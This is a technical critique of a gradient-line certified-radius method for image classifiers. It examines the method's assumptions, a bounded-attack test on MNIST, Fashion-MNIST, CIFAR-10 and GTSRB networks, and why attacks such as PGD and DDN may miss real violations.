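Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed bounds on the Hessian for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and softplus. They used the bounds to turn the search for the nearest boundary point into a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. When the solution of that problem lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest point. This happened for 44% of MNIST inputs on a two-layer network, 23% on a three-layer one and 20% on a four-layer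 one. Singla and Feizi warn that deep networks trained without a penalty on curvature can have very large Hessian bounds, which make the certified radii small. Such bounds would also make the guaranteed σ small.

### The assumptions

The theorem rests on three assumptions about the score:

- f is smooth: it has derivatives of every order.
- f is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary within a bounded region.
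- The gradient of f is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues concede that none of the three holds in general, but they argue that this is no real restriction for neural classifiers.

The assumption that the boundary is bounded is the easiest to defend. Brau and colleagues give a counterexample showing that some such condition is necessary. The score f(a, b) = b − sin(a²) is smooth and its gradient never vanishes, but its boundary is a wave that oscillates faster and faster as a grows, so no single distance σ works everywhere, however small. Real inputs such as images, however, stay within a bounded region. Brau and colleagues leave the score unchanged on that region and add a term outside it that grows with the square of the distance from the origin. A network's score can change only at a limited rate, so the added term eventually makes the total positive, which keeps the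 boundary bounded. The modified classifier gives the same answers wherever they matter, provided that the unchanged region is large enough to contain the perturbed inputs and the nearest boundary points.

A zero gradient on the boundary is also a minor worry for a smooth score. By Sard's theorem, adding almost any tiny constant to the score removes the problem. The gradient on the boundary can still be extremely small, which is enough to make σ useless.

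Smoothness is the serious difficulty. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, has a kink wherever the largest values tie. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks in the experiment use max pooling, and the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-32, which uses ReLUs in its standard form. Singla and Feizi exclude ReLU networks from their Hessian bound because of the kinks. Computing the Hessian of a ReLU network directly does not help, because it is zero wherever it exists, and the formulas above would then give an unlimited validity distance.

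The search can miss a square boundary even when it starts very close to it. The score f(x, y) = max(|x|, |y|) − 1 is zero on a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and a small ReLU network can compute it exactly. Take the input (1.01, 1.005), which is just outside a corner, about 0.011 from the boundary. The horizontal coordinate is larger, so the gradient is horizontal and the search moves left. But the vertical coordinate stays at 1.005, so the score never falls below 0.005 and the search line passes above the square. The same happens at (1 + 2s, 1 + s) for every positive s, however small, so this classifier has no positive validity distance with 1.461 or any other divisor.

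Brau and colleagues reply that, in a practical domain, one can regard f as the quantised version of a smooth function. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a kink and a very tight curve can be indistinguishable. Such a smooth function does exist, and so does σ, but the reply doesn't show that σ is large enough to be useful, because it leaves out the function's curvature. Any smooth function that stays within 0.000001 of |s| must have a second derivative of at least 250,000 somewhere near the kink. If a kink like this lies on the boundary and the gradient there has length 1, the validity distance guaranteed by the Hessian formula is less than 0.000001. For the square, the true validity distance would also be tiny, because slightly rounding the corners helps only inputs within about the rounding's width of a corner.

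A more promising defence is empirical. A trained network has many kinks, and each may change the gradient only slightly. Over the distances that matter for an attack, their combined effect might resemble gentle curvature, in which case t(x)/ρ might be safe for the reason the theorem gives. This would have to be checked on particular trained networks, because it can't be proved from a theorem about smooth functions.

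Slope certificates avoid the problem because they hold with or without kinks and at any distance from the boundary. For more than two classes, the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius as the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 · L, where L now limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers usually makes L far too large, so the approach works best with networks built to have a small, known L. In the ideal case, a two-class score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 around the boundary. Near the boundary, the score then equals the distance to the boundary, up to its sign, and the gradient points straight at the nearest boundary point. There, t(x) equals d(x) and no divisor is needed.

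The classifiers in the attack test were not designed this way. They also have more than two classes, but this adds little difficulty. In the closest-boundary version, the theorem only has to hold for the rival with the nearest boundary, because searching towards the other rivals can lower the final estimate but never below d(x). Brau and colleagues used this version for the attacks, but on networks with kinks and with an estimated σ, so the attacks test whether the theorem's result holds beyond its assumptions.

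## How the bounded-attack test was run and what it found

Brau and colleagues ran the attack test on four ordinary image classifiers of modest size, one for each dataset. The classifiers were trained without adversarial examples.

The MNIST network is a LeNet, an early design with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It was trained for 5 epochs, or passes through the training images, and misclassifies 1% of the test images. The Fashion-MNIST network has the same structure, was trained for 30 epochs and misclassifies 9%. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-32 that was trained for 182 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images and has an error rate of 8.8%. The GTSRB network is MicronNet, a compact network for traffic signs that takes images of 48 × 48 pixels. It was trained on about 39,000 images with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and misclassifies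 1.2% of the test images.

### Estimating where the guarantee holds

Brau and colleagues estimate the validity distance σ(ρ), within which the theorem guarantees the claimed radius, in four steps:

1. Draw a random 60% of the test images.
2. For each image, compute the gradient-line distance t(x) and the reference distance.
3. Keep the images for which t(x) is more than ρ times the reference distance.
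4. Take the smallest reference distance among the images kept. This is the estimate, σ̂.

In an invented example, five images have reference distances of 0.05, 0.09, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.30, and gradient-line distances of 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50. The ratios of gradient-line distance to reference distance are 1.20, 1.33, 1.54, 1.25 and 1.67. With ρ* ≈ 1.461, the third and fifth ratios exceed the limit, so σ̂ is 0.13, the third image's reference distance. The fourth image satisfies the inequality, but its reference distance of 0.20 is greater than σ̂.

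The estimates for the closest-boundary version with bisection are as follows.

| Divisor ρ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| ρ* ≈ 1.461 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

With a larger divisor, fewer images fail, so σ̂ rises or stays the same. The fast-outer-boundary version does worse, with a σ̂ at ρ* of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on GTSRB. Brau and colleagues attacked only the closest-boundary version with bisection, reasoning that a larger σ̂ means more images are tested.

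They acknowledge that σ̂ is only an upper bound on the true σ. Every image kept in step 3 is a real violation, since the compute-intensive attacks found a perturbation shorter than its claimed radius. The theorem's guarantee cannot extend as far as any violation, and each violation's true distance is at most its reference distance. A violation missed by the sample or by those attacks could lie closer to the boundary, and finding it would lower the estimate.

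Brau and colleagues also treat σ̂ as a measure of how regular a network's boundary is. The two LeNets have the same structure, and their values at ρ* differ by a factor of seven. But each value depends on a single image and could change considerably with a different random 60%, so σ̂ is a noisy way to compare networks.

At ρ*, 970 images from MNIST, 715 from Fashion-MNIST, 852 from CIFAR-10 and 745 from GTSRB lie within σ̂ of the boundary. These are only 11% to 16% of the images in the earlier comparison of average distances, which had already left out the images farthest from the boundary.

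### The attacks and their budgets

The attack budget for each image is t(x)/ρ*. Computing it doesn't require the reference distance, which is used only to sort the results afterwards. Within σ̂, the budgets are small, averaging 0.27 on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on GTSRB.

Brau and colleagues ran four attacks with Foolbox, an open-source library: the fast gradient method, projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool and decoupled direction and norm (DDN). DeepFool and DDN don't limit the length of a perturbation as they search, so the library shortens any that exceeds the budget, t(x)/ρ*. According to *Foolbox Attacks*, the documentation of a tool built on the library, some of these shortened perturbations do not change the class. For example, if the budget is 0.30 and the shortest perturbation DDN finds has length 0.34, cutting it to 0.30 will usually return the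 image to its original class.

The manuscript gives no settings for the attacks, so it is unknown whether the experiment used Foolbox's defaults. By default, Foolbox runs Euclidean PGD for 50 steps from a random starting point, with each step 2.5% of the budget. DeepFool takes at most 50 steps and considers only the ten most likely classes, although GTSRB has 43. DDN takes 100 steps, whereas Brau and colleagues list 1,000 evaluations per image for it in their comparison of distances. The radius of DDN's sphere starts at 1.0 and changes by 5% at each step. Shrinking it to 0.03, the average budget on Fashion-MNIST within σ̂, would take nearly 70 of the 100 steps and leave few for improving the direction.

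Brau and colleagues appear to have used the Euclidean version of PGD, although Foolbox uses the plain name "PGD" for the maximum-norm attack and has a separate name for the Euclidean one. A budget of 0.27 in the maximum norm would let the attack change every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.27. An ordinary network would rarely withstand that, but almost no attacks within σ̂ succeeded.

### How to read the success curves

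Brau and colleagues plot the results as one graph per dataset, with one curve per attack. The horizontal axis is the reference distance. At each distance, the curve shows the number of successful attacks on images no farther than that from the boundary, divided by the number at the right-hand edge of the graph, so every curve ends at 1.

The plot captioned "cumulative attack success rate" shows what share of the attack's successes were on images within a given distance of the boundary. A height of 0.3 at distance 0.8 means that 30% of the successes were on images within 0.8 of the boundary, not that the attack succeeded on 30% of those images.

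Suppose 1,000 images lie within 0.8 of the boundary and 7,000 lie farther away. If an attack succeeds on 3 of the near images and 7 of the others, its curve has a height of 0.3 at distance 0.8, and its success rates are 0.3% and 0.1%. If another attack succeeds on 300 of the near images and 700 of the others, its curve has the same height at that distance, but its success rates are 30% and 10%. The manuscript does not report the total number of successes, so readers cannot recover the success rates from the curves.

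Rescaling also hides small counts. If an attack succeeded 2,000 times, a single success within σ̂ would raise its curve by 0.0005, which is too little to see on a printed graph. Readers therefore have to get the number of successes within σ̂ from the text and the caption, which disagree for two datasets.

### The count within σ̂

Brau and colleagues report that none of the four attacks succeeded on MNIST or GTSRB images closer to the boundary than σ̂. A few attacks succeeded on such images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The text of the accepted manuscript gives one image for each of these two datasets, but the figure caption gives three for Fashion-MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. The January 2022 preprint gives one image for each in its text and "1 sample overall" in its caption.

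| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ̂ at ρ* | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Images within σ̂ | 970 | 715 | 852 | 745 |
| Images with a successful attack, from the text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Images with a successful attack, from the caption | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Images with a claimed radius at least as large as the reference distance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The larger numbers cannot come from counting one image once per attack, because there were only four attacks and the caption gives five for CIFAR-10. They may come from the change in the reference distance between the two versions. Adding DeepFool and DDN could only lower an image's reference distance, which may have moved some successfully attacked images below σ̂. The sentence in the text, which is the same in both versions, would then be out of date. With either count, the attacks succeeded on fewer than 0.6%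 of the images within σ̂.

The last row of the table comes from a different experiment, in which Brau and colleagues compare their claimed radius with CLEVER, an earlier estimate of a safe radius. They report the percentage of images within σ̂ for which the claimed radius was not below the reference distance. The counts in the table are calculated from those percentages. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, these counts agree with the text but not with the caption. If the caption is correct, the bounded attacks must have found perturbations shorter than the reference distance for at least two images on Fashion-MNIST and four on CIFAR-10.

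The reverse problem occurs on MNIST and GTSRB, where the bounded attacks apparently missed at least one and three false claims, respectively. A claimed radius above the reference distance is false whether or not a bounded attack succeeds. These counts leave out one such image per dataset, because it may be the one that set σ̂, which lies exactly at that distance. The remaining images are closer to the boundary and belong to the 40% that played no part in setting σ̂.

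Brau and colleagues do not comment on this difference. The bounded attacks may have used fewer steps than the attacks behind the reference distance, or limits on pixel values may have stopped them. The zeros on MNIST and GTSRB mean only that four attacks found no violations, and the same manuscript contains evidence of violations in that region.

### Successes farther from the boundary

Beyond σ̂, the attacks succeed on all four datasets. Brau and colleagues note that the number of successes rises with distance, but this count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The curves are more useful for showing where successes begin and how steeply the count rises.

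On MNIST and GTSRB, the rise begins slightly beyond σ̂. Brau and colleagues conclude that the inequality t(x) ≤ ρ*d(x) holds slightly beyond their estimate. This cannot be true of every image, because the image that determined σ̂ violates the inequality at exactly that distance. Either the attacks missed this image too, or a single success was too small to see on the graph.

Most images in the comparison lie beyond σ̂, so applying t(x)/ρ* to all of them would produce some false claims.

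### Whether the attacks had to produce valid images

The claimed radius also covers perturbations that produce impossible pixel values, such as negative brightness. An attack confined to valid images may therefore fail where an unrestricted one would succeed.

A linear example with two pixels shows the difference. Let the score be f(a, b) = 0.8a + 0.6b − 0.1, and let the image be (0, 0.5). The score is 0.2 and the gradient has length 1, so the distance to the boundary is 0.2. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.16, −0.12), which would make the first pixel negative. If both pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the shortest perturbation leaves the first pixel unchanged and lowers the second by 0.333. A claimed radius of 0.30 is therefore false, but no attack confined to valid images could show this, because none reaches the boundary within 0.30.

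The effect could matter on MNIST, where most of each image is black background that an attack can only brighten. If the attacks that set the reference distance had no such limit, the effect would also help explain why the bounded attacks missed known violations on MNIST.

Brau and colleagues do not say whether the attacks in the test had pixel limits. Their description of the attacks uses the word "clipped", but in Foolbox this refers to cutting a perturbation to the attack budget, and the range of pixel values is a separate setting. Foolbox's introductory example sets this range to 0 to 1 when it prepares a model for attack, and an older example does the same while passing the mean and standard deviation for normalisation separately. If Brau and colleagues followed these examples and the attacks respected the range, the test was easier to pass than the claim requires, but this would not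 be so if they set a very wide range.

Brau and colleagues normalised the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with a common mean and standard deviation and standardised the GTSRB images, but they do not specify whether the distances refer to the original brightness values or the normalised ones. Dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.3, for instance, would make every distance 3.3 times as large. Anyone reusing a value such as σ̂ = 0.59 would need to know which scale it belongs to.

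On the original scale from 0 to 1, the smallest budgets would be tiny. A Euclidean perturbation of 0.03, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 0.001. That is roughly a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so rounding to the nearest level would erase the perturbation. An attacker who had to supply an ordinary image file would therefore face a harder task than the one in the test. But the claim also covers changes smaller than one step, so a proper test should allow them.

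### A version of the test that matches deployment

The test measures whether attacks succeed on images whose reference distance is below σ̂. A user with a new image doesn't know its reference distance, and relies on the gradient-line search to avoid the computation needed to find it. The result therefore concerns images that the user can't identify without that computation.

The rule d(x) ≥ min( t(x)/ρ*, σ ), which follows from the theorem, avoids this difficulty. Replacing the unknown σ with its estimate gives a claimed radius that a user can compute:

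r(x) = min( t(x)/ρ*, σ̂ ).

A test of this claim would run as follows:

1. Set σ̂ with expensive attacks on one group of images.
2. For every correctly classified image in a second group, compute t(x) and then r(x).
3. Attack each of these images within r(x), without selecting any by reference distance and without pixel limits.
4. Count the successes over the whole second group.

Brau and colleagues did not run this version. The cap would make many claims much smaller, as their average gradient-line distances show.

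| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average t(x) | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 |
| Claimed radius for an image with this t(x), uncapped | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Claimed radius for the same image, capped at σ̂ | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the cap applies whenever t(x) is above 0.19. An image with t(x) = 0.16 keeps its claimed radius of 0.11, while images with t(x) = 0.30 and t(x) = 3.0 both get a radius of 0.13. The method would then give most images far from the boundary the same radius, regardless of the search result.

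If the reference distances were exact, the capped test would contain the same violations as the original test within σ̂. A capped claim is false when d(x) is below both t(x)/ρ* and σ̂, and those are the images on which an attack within σ̂ could succeed. Attacking the remaining images would add no violations, because their boundaries would be at least σ̂ away and their budgets at most σ̂.

Adding these images would still lower the success rate. The four known violations on GTSRB are 0.54% of the 745 images within σ̂, which describes the risk near the boundary. They are only 0.07% of the 5,485 GTSRB images in the distance comparison, which describes the risk over that whole set. A report of the capped test should therefore give the number of successes and the number of images, and list separately the images whose claims the cap reduced.

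The capped test is more informative when a reference distance is wrong. Suppose an MNIST image has a true boundary distance of 0.45, but the compute-heavy attacks find no adversarial example closer than 0.70. If t(x) is 0.80, the claimed radius is 0.55, which is too large. The original test places this image beyond σ̂ = 0.59, where a successful attack does not count against the guarantee. The capped test limits attacks on the image to a distance of 0.55 and counts any success against the guarantee.

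The experiment would also take less computation to run on a large scale. Only the images used to set σ̂ need a reference distance, so the second group could be much larger than the first. A brief literature search found no such experiment, and no replication or later use of the original test. The published evidence for the method's claimed radius on trained networks still appears to come from one network for each of four datasets.

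## Whether the attacks could have found a violation

On MNIST and GTSRB, the bounded attacks apparently found no violation of at least four claims that more computationally intensive attacks had shown to be false. A count of zero violations therefore depends on the attacks as well as on the claims. The detection probability, which is the chance that an attack finds a violation where one exists, can be exactly zero even for an attack that works well in other experiments.

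### Attacks that stay on the search line

With two classes, a continuous score cannot change sign without passing through zero, so it keeps the same sign along the gradient line at every distance below t(x). The attack budget t(x)/ρ is always less than t(x). An attack that tries only points on this line therefore fails on every input, whether or not the claimed radius is correct.

With two classes, the Euclidean fast gradient method is an attack of this kind. It takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, which is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This gradient points in the same direction as the search for t(x), so the step stays on the search line.

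In the ellipse example, the point (0.5, 0.02) has a claimed radius of 0.996, but the boundary is only 0.938 away. A step of length 0.996 along the gradient ends at (1.48, 0.18), well inside the ellipse, where the score is −0.42. A step of the same length straight up ends outside the ellipse at (0.5, 1.016), where the score is +0.10, so the answer changes.

DeepFool also fails here, although it can in principle change direction. Its first step has length 3.70 and lands far outside the ellipse, so the attack stops before computing a second gradient. Foolbox then shortens this perturbation to the budget, which again gives the point (1.48, 0.18).

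With more than two classes, the argument holds only approximately. If l is the correct class and pⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to rival j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(fₗ − fⱼ), summed over the rivals.

The fast gradient method thus follows a weighted mixture of the directions used to compute t(x). Suppose two rivals have perpendicular gradients of equal length. If their probabilities are 0.019 and 0.001, the attack's direction is only 3° from the search direction for the likelier rival. If both probabilities are 0.01, it is 45° from each rival's search direction.

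Even a step exactly along one of the search directions can succeed when there are several classes. The closest-boundary version checks only for a tie with class A when it searches towards A, so the line may enter class B at a distance below t(x). The graphs by Brau and colleagues include a curve for the fast gradient method on each dataset, which implies that the method succeeded on some images. But when one rival class has nearly all the remaining probability, a failure of this attack adds little evidence.

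An attack along the line can still expose a mistake in the root search. If the search returns a crossing at 0.9 when the line is also outside the class between 0.3 and 0.5, the budget is 0.62. Testing many points on the line would find the earlier crossing, but a single step of length 0.62 would miss it because that point is back inside the class.

### Too few steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after every step, so it can leave the search line. From (0.5, 0.02), it first moves almost horizontally. As the vertical coordinate grows, the gradient turns upwards, and the attack slowly curves towards the nearer part of the boundary. If each step is 2.5% of the budget, the attack is still inside the ellipse after 50 steps and crosses the boundary after about 73.

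| Attack from (0.5, 0.02) with a budget of 0.996 | End point | Score | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | (1.48, 0.18) | −0.42 | No |
| DeepFool, shortened to the budget | (1.48, 0.18) | −0.42 | No |
| PGD, 50 steps | (1.20, 0.73) | −0.11 | No |
| PGD, 100 steps | (0.91, 0.93) | +0.07 | Yes |
| One step straight up | (0.50, 1.02) | +0.10 | Yes |

These PGD runs start exactly at the input. Foolbox's default is 50 steps from a random starting point, which may make the route shorter or longer. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) changes direction faster if it takes larger steps. With steps of length 1 and a sphere whose radius changes by 5% at each step, it finds a perturbation below 0.996 in about ten steps.

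Running PGD for more steps does not always help. At (0.5, 0), on the long axis, the claimed radius is 1.027 and the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.957. The gradient has no vertical component anywhere on the axis, so PGD moves to the edge of its permitted ball and stays there. A random start would solve this problem, because almost every starting point lies off the axis.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a published defence whose evaluation had used too few attack steps. The original evaluation reported that the network classified 60.15% of the images correctly under attack. A bug in its code also let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 reduced the accuracy to 1% or less. Zimmermann and colleagues made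 both changes together, so their result does not show how much each one mattered.

### Poor losses and gradient masking

The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They scored each implementation by how close its perturbations came to the shortest found by any attack, and a score of 100% meant it matched the shortest on every image. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, they tested APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In the Euclidean norm, one library's version scored 95.9% and the original code scored 36.2%. They observed that the original used cross-entropy, whereas the library used a loss based on differences between class scores.

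A PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss can fail because the network's scores are too large. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score 1.2 higher than the other class, which then has probability 0.23. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the predictions, the boundary, d(x) or t(x), but it raises the score difference to 120 and lowers the other class's probability to about 10⁻⁵². In single-precision arithmetic, this probability and the gradient of the loss both round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attack on the score difference would work as before.

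Gradient masking is the general term for this effect, in which some property of the network makes its gradients useless to an attacker without moving the boundary farther away. The attack fails, so the network looks robust. Zimmermann and colleagues mention defences with vanishing gradients and defences built around activation functions that jump from one value to another. Such a function is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero.

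A gradient can also be large and point the wrong way. In the one-dimensional score f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the sine term changes the score by at most 0.01, but the slope ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. An attack that follows this slope often starts by moving away from the boundary.

A claimed radius becomes too large when the gradient at x points away from the nearest part of the boundary. The search for t(x) would have the same problem, because gradient-based attacks also start from that gradient. False claims and failed attacks therefore tend to occur on the same inputs, so an attack that finds 95% of adversarial examples on ordinary images may find a much smaller share of the violations.

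Brau and colleagues trained their networks without any defence, so there is no particular reason to suspect gradient masking. The loss is also unlikely to saturate for images within σ̂ of the boundary, because their top class usually has only a small lead. A misleading gradient at x is a greater concern.

### Random sampling inside the ball

Random perturbations avoid these problems because they do not depend on the gradient, but they are nearly useless for finding violations in high dimensions. They would work in the two-dimensional ellipse example. About 1% of the disc of radius 0.996 around the point lies outside the ellipse, so a few hundred random samples would almost certainly show that the claim is false.

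Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove this for a flat boundary at distance d from an input with n coordinates. If a point is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r ≥ d around the input, the probability that it lies beyond the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

If we keep the ellipse example's distance and radius but use the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, this bound is about 10⁻³⁷¹. It is so small because a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. A random perturbation of length 0.996 typically moves the image only about 0.996/√784 ≈ 0.036 towards a given boundary, but the image has to move 0.938 to reach it.

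Sutton and colleagues also split each dataset into two-class problems, trained a network on each and attacked the images with a gradient-based method. Around each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls of several sizes. The table gives their median results on Fashion-MNIST test images, next to the theorem's bound for a single sample.

| Ball radius, relative to the adversarial perturbation | Bound for one sample (flat boundary, n = 784) | Images misclassified by any of 2,000 samples |
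|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.09% |
| 5 times | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 13.35% |
| 10 times | 0.01 | 57.43% |

Sampling worked better on the trained networks than it would have if their decision boundaries were flat. Their boundaries may curve around the image. The gradient-based attack may also have missed the shortest perturbation, in which case the balls were larger relative to d(x) than the table suggests. Even so, when the ball had twice the radius of a known adversarial perturbation, sampling exposed fewer than one in a thousand of the vulnerable images. A claimed radius that exceeds d(x) by 5% or 10% would be much harder to refute this way. On ImageNet, with about 150,000 coordinates per image, sampling from a ball ten times as large still exposed only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

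### Comparing attacks with exact distances

Measuring detection probability requires inputs on which a violation is known to exist. If the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is available, any attack budget slightly above that distance ensures that a violation exists.

The 2017 comparison by Carlini and colleagues gives exact distances to the decision boundary for small MNIST networks. On a network trained to resist attacks, 81 of the 90 searches for the shortest perturbation finished. The strong attack's perturbations averaged 0.211 in the maximum norm, and the provably shortest ones averaged 0.193. Where such a gap exists, an attack with a budget between the two values can miss a real violation.

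The largest gaps between the attack's distances and the exact minima arose when gradient descent began by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. Random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step in the right direction led the attack to the exact minimum. When the attack did badly for one wrong label on an image, it often did badly for other labels on the same image. For one image of a 9, the exact minima were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's results. Repeating a similar search with another target or random start may therefore add less evidence than an independent search would.

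Exact distances can also be computed for polynomial networks, whose units raise a number to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. The boundary between two classes is then the solution set of a polynomial equation, and the line from the input to the nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* writes this condition, together with the boundary equation, as a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. The algorithm starts from a simple system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the required one, and tracks every solution as the system changes. The distance from the input to the nearest real solution is d(x).

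For the ellipse point (0.5, 0.02), the system has four real solutions, at distances of 0.938, 0.977, 1.500 and 2.500. The third is close to the tip that the gradient points towards. A local search might converge to it, but the algebraic method compares all four.

Polynomial networks are smooth, as the theorem behind t(x)/ρ requires, so they would make a good test of both the claimed radius and the attacks. But the number of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limits the method to small problems. A detection probability measured on a small polynomial network also may not carry over to a ReLU network the size of those in the attack test.

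### Planting adversarial examples

Another control makes sure that an adversarial example exists by building it into the network. Zimmermann and colleagues do this while keeping most of the network unchanged. For each image x and budget ε, their test works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε around x, and others on its surface.
2. Run all of them through every layer of the original network except the last.
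3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points, including x, from the surface points without error.
4. Attack the modified network with the method used in the original evaluation.

Every surface point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an adequate attack should succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on at least 95% of images. To check that the task is not too easy, they also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. They applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defences, all of which stronger attacks broke. Of the 13 evaluations, 11 failed the test, including the one with 20 PGD steps, which scored 4%.

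Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because two of the 13 evaluations passed although they were flawed. In one, the attack worked but the code called it incorrectly. In the other, random points succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test could not distinguish a good attack from a poor one.

Brau and colleagues report no control of this kind, but the same one would fit their attack test, with ε set to t(x)/ρ* for each image. It would show whether the attacks can work with such small budgets and on those networks' features. The planted examples would still differ from real violations, because they lie at random places on the surface, whereas real violations arise where a misleading gradient has inflated t(x).

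Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers by planting adversarial examples that attacks would miss. A verifier has a bug if it claims to prove that no adversarial example exists where one was planted. Most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so the attack has to miss the planted example for the proof procedure to be tested.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks with two classes and inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted a random counterexample near the edge of the permitted region around each. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at the planted point and to resist PGD everywhere else in the region. They kept the margin of the wrong answer small because a large margin made the point easier to find. Training on each new attack tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so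 they trained on a stored set of up to 300 recent perturbations per input.

They then searched for adversarial examples with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. These searches missed a known violation around 206 of the 260 inputs (79%), despite up to five million gradient steps per input.

Zhou and colleagues trained their networks specifically to hide the counterexamples, so that figure is not an estimate for ordinary networks. On the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified point. The permitted regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2, so the attacks had to find a very small part of each region. The result does prove that a long search with several strong attacks can still have a low probability of finding a counterexample,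 even in as few as ten dimensions.

The planted examples exposed errors in three verifiers. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software package that computed wrong bounds for some average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of numbers with its mean. The error arose because the code treated the distance between neighbouring patches as always equal to the patch size. The package's developers used the test cases to fix it. The third, a 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly certified robustness for 90% of the planted cases on one vision transformer and all of them on another. The cause remained unknown.

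The annual neural network verification competition has since adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network, the same type of network as the ResNet-32 in the attack test.

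### Stronger attacks and checks that they work

Two of the four attacks used by Brau and colleagues did badly in AttackBench. On CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, Foolbox's DeepFool scored 40.6% and the fast gradient method 37.9%, both among the five worst results. DDN shared first place with APGD at 92.9%. Four of the five CIFAR-10 networks in that comparison had defences, so the ranking might differ on networks without them. The ranking still suggests that most of the evidence in the attack test came from DDN and PGD.

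No attack scored 100%, and Cinà and colleagues recommend combining several. A combination succeeds if any of its attacks does, so adding an attack can only raise the detection probability. The gain is largest when the attacks fail for different reasons. Two runs of PGD with different losses may complement each other better than PGD and a single gradient step do.

The implementation needs checking as well. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they tested. In one library, APGD restarted five times by default instead of once, so it used up its 2,000 network passes before trying smaller perturbations. Its score for the ℓ1 norm fell from about 91% to 26%. The test of t(x)/ρ also needs a different budget for each image, and they report that only one of the six libraries they tested, AdvLib, lets a fixed-budget attack do this within a batch. A tester using Foolbox would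 have to attack the images one at a time or group those with equal budgets.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic indicators that an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, and a procedure for choosing the fix. A simpler check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. Without it, an attack should be able to change the model's answer on every image, so a success rate below 100% points to a faulty attack. Keeping the best point of a run also matters, because many implementations return the last point even when an earlier one succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

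The reference distances make it possible to check the attacks on the same images and networks as the test. If an image's reference distance is 0.30, a perturbation of that length is known to change the answer, so an attack with a budget of 0.315 can succeed. Running the bounded attacks on many images with budgets 5%, 10% and 20% above the reference distance would show how often they detect a violation of each size. This would probably overestimate the detection rate, because the reference distance is most likely to be too large on images with misleading gradients. On those images, a budget 5% above it would exceed d(x) by more than 5%, making a violation easier to find.

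## What zero successes establish

Even an attack with a high detection probability cannot prove that a claimed radius is correct. The claim covers all of the infinitely many perturbations shorter than the radius, and a failed attack rules out only the ones it tried. Any one of these perturbations refutes the claim for that input if it changes the answer.

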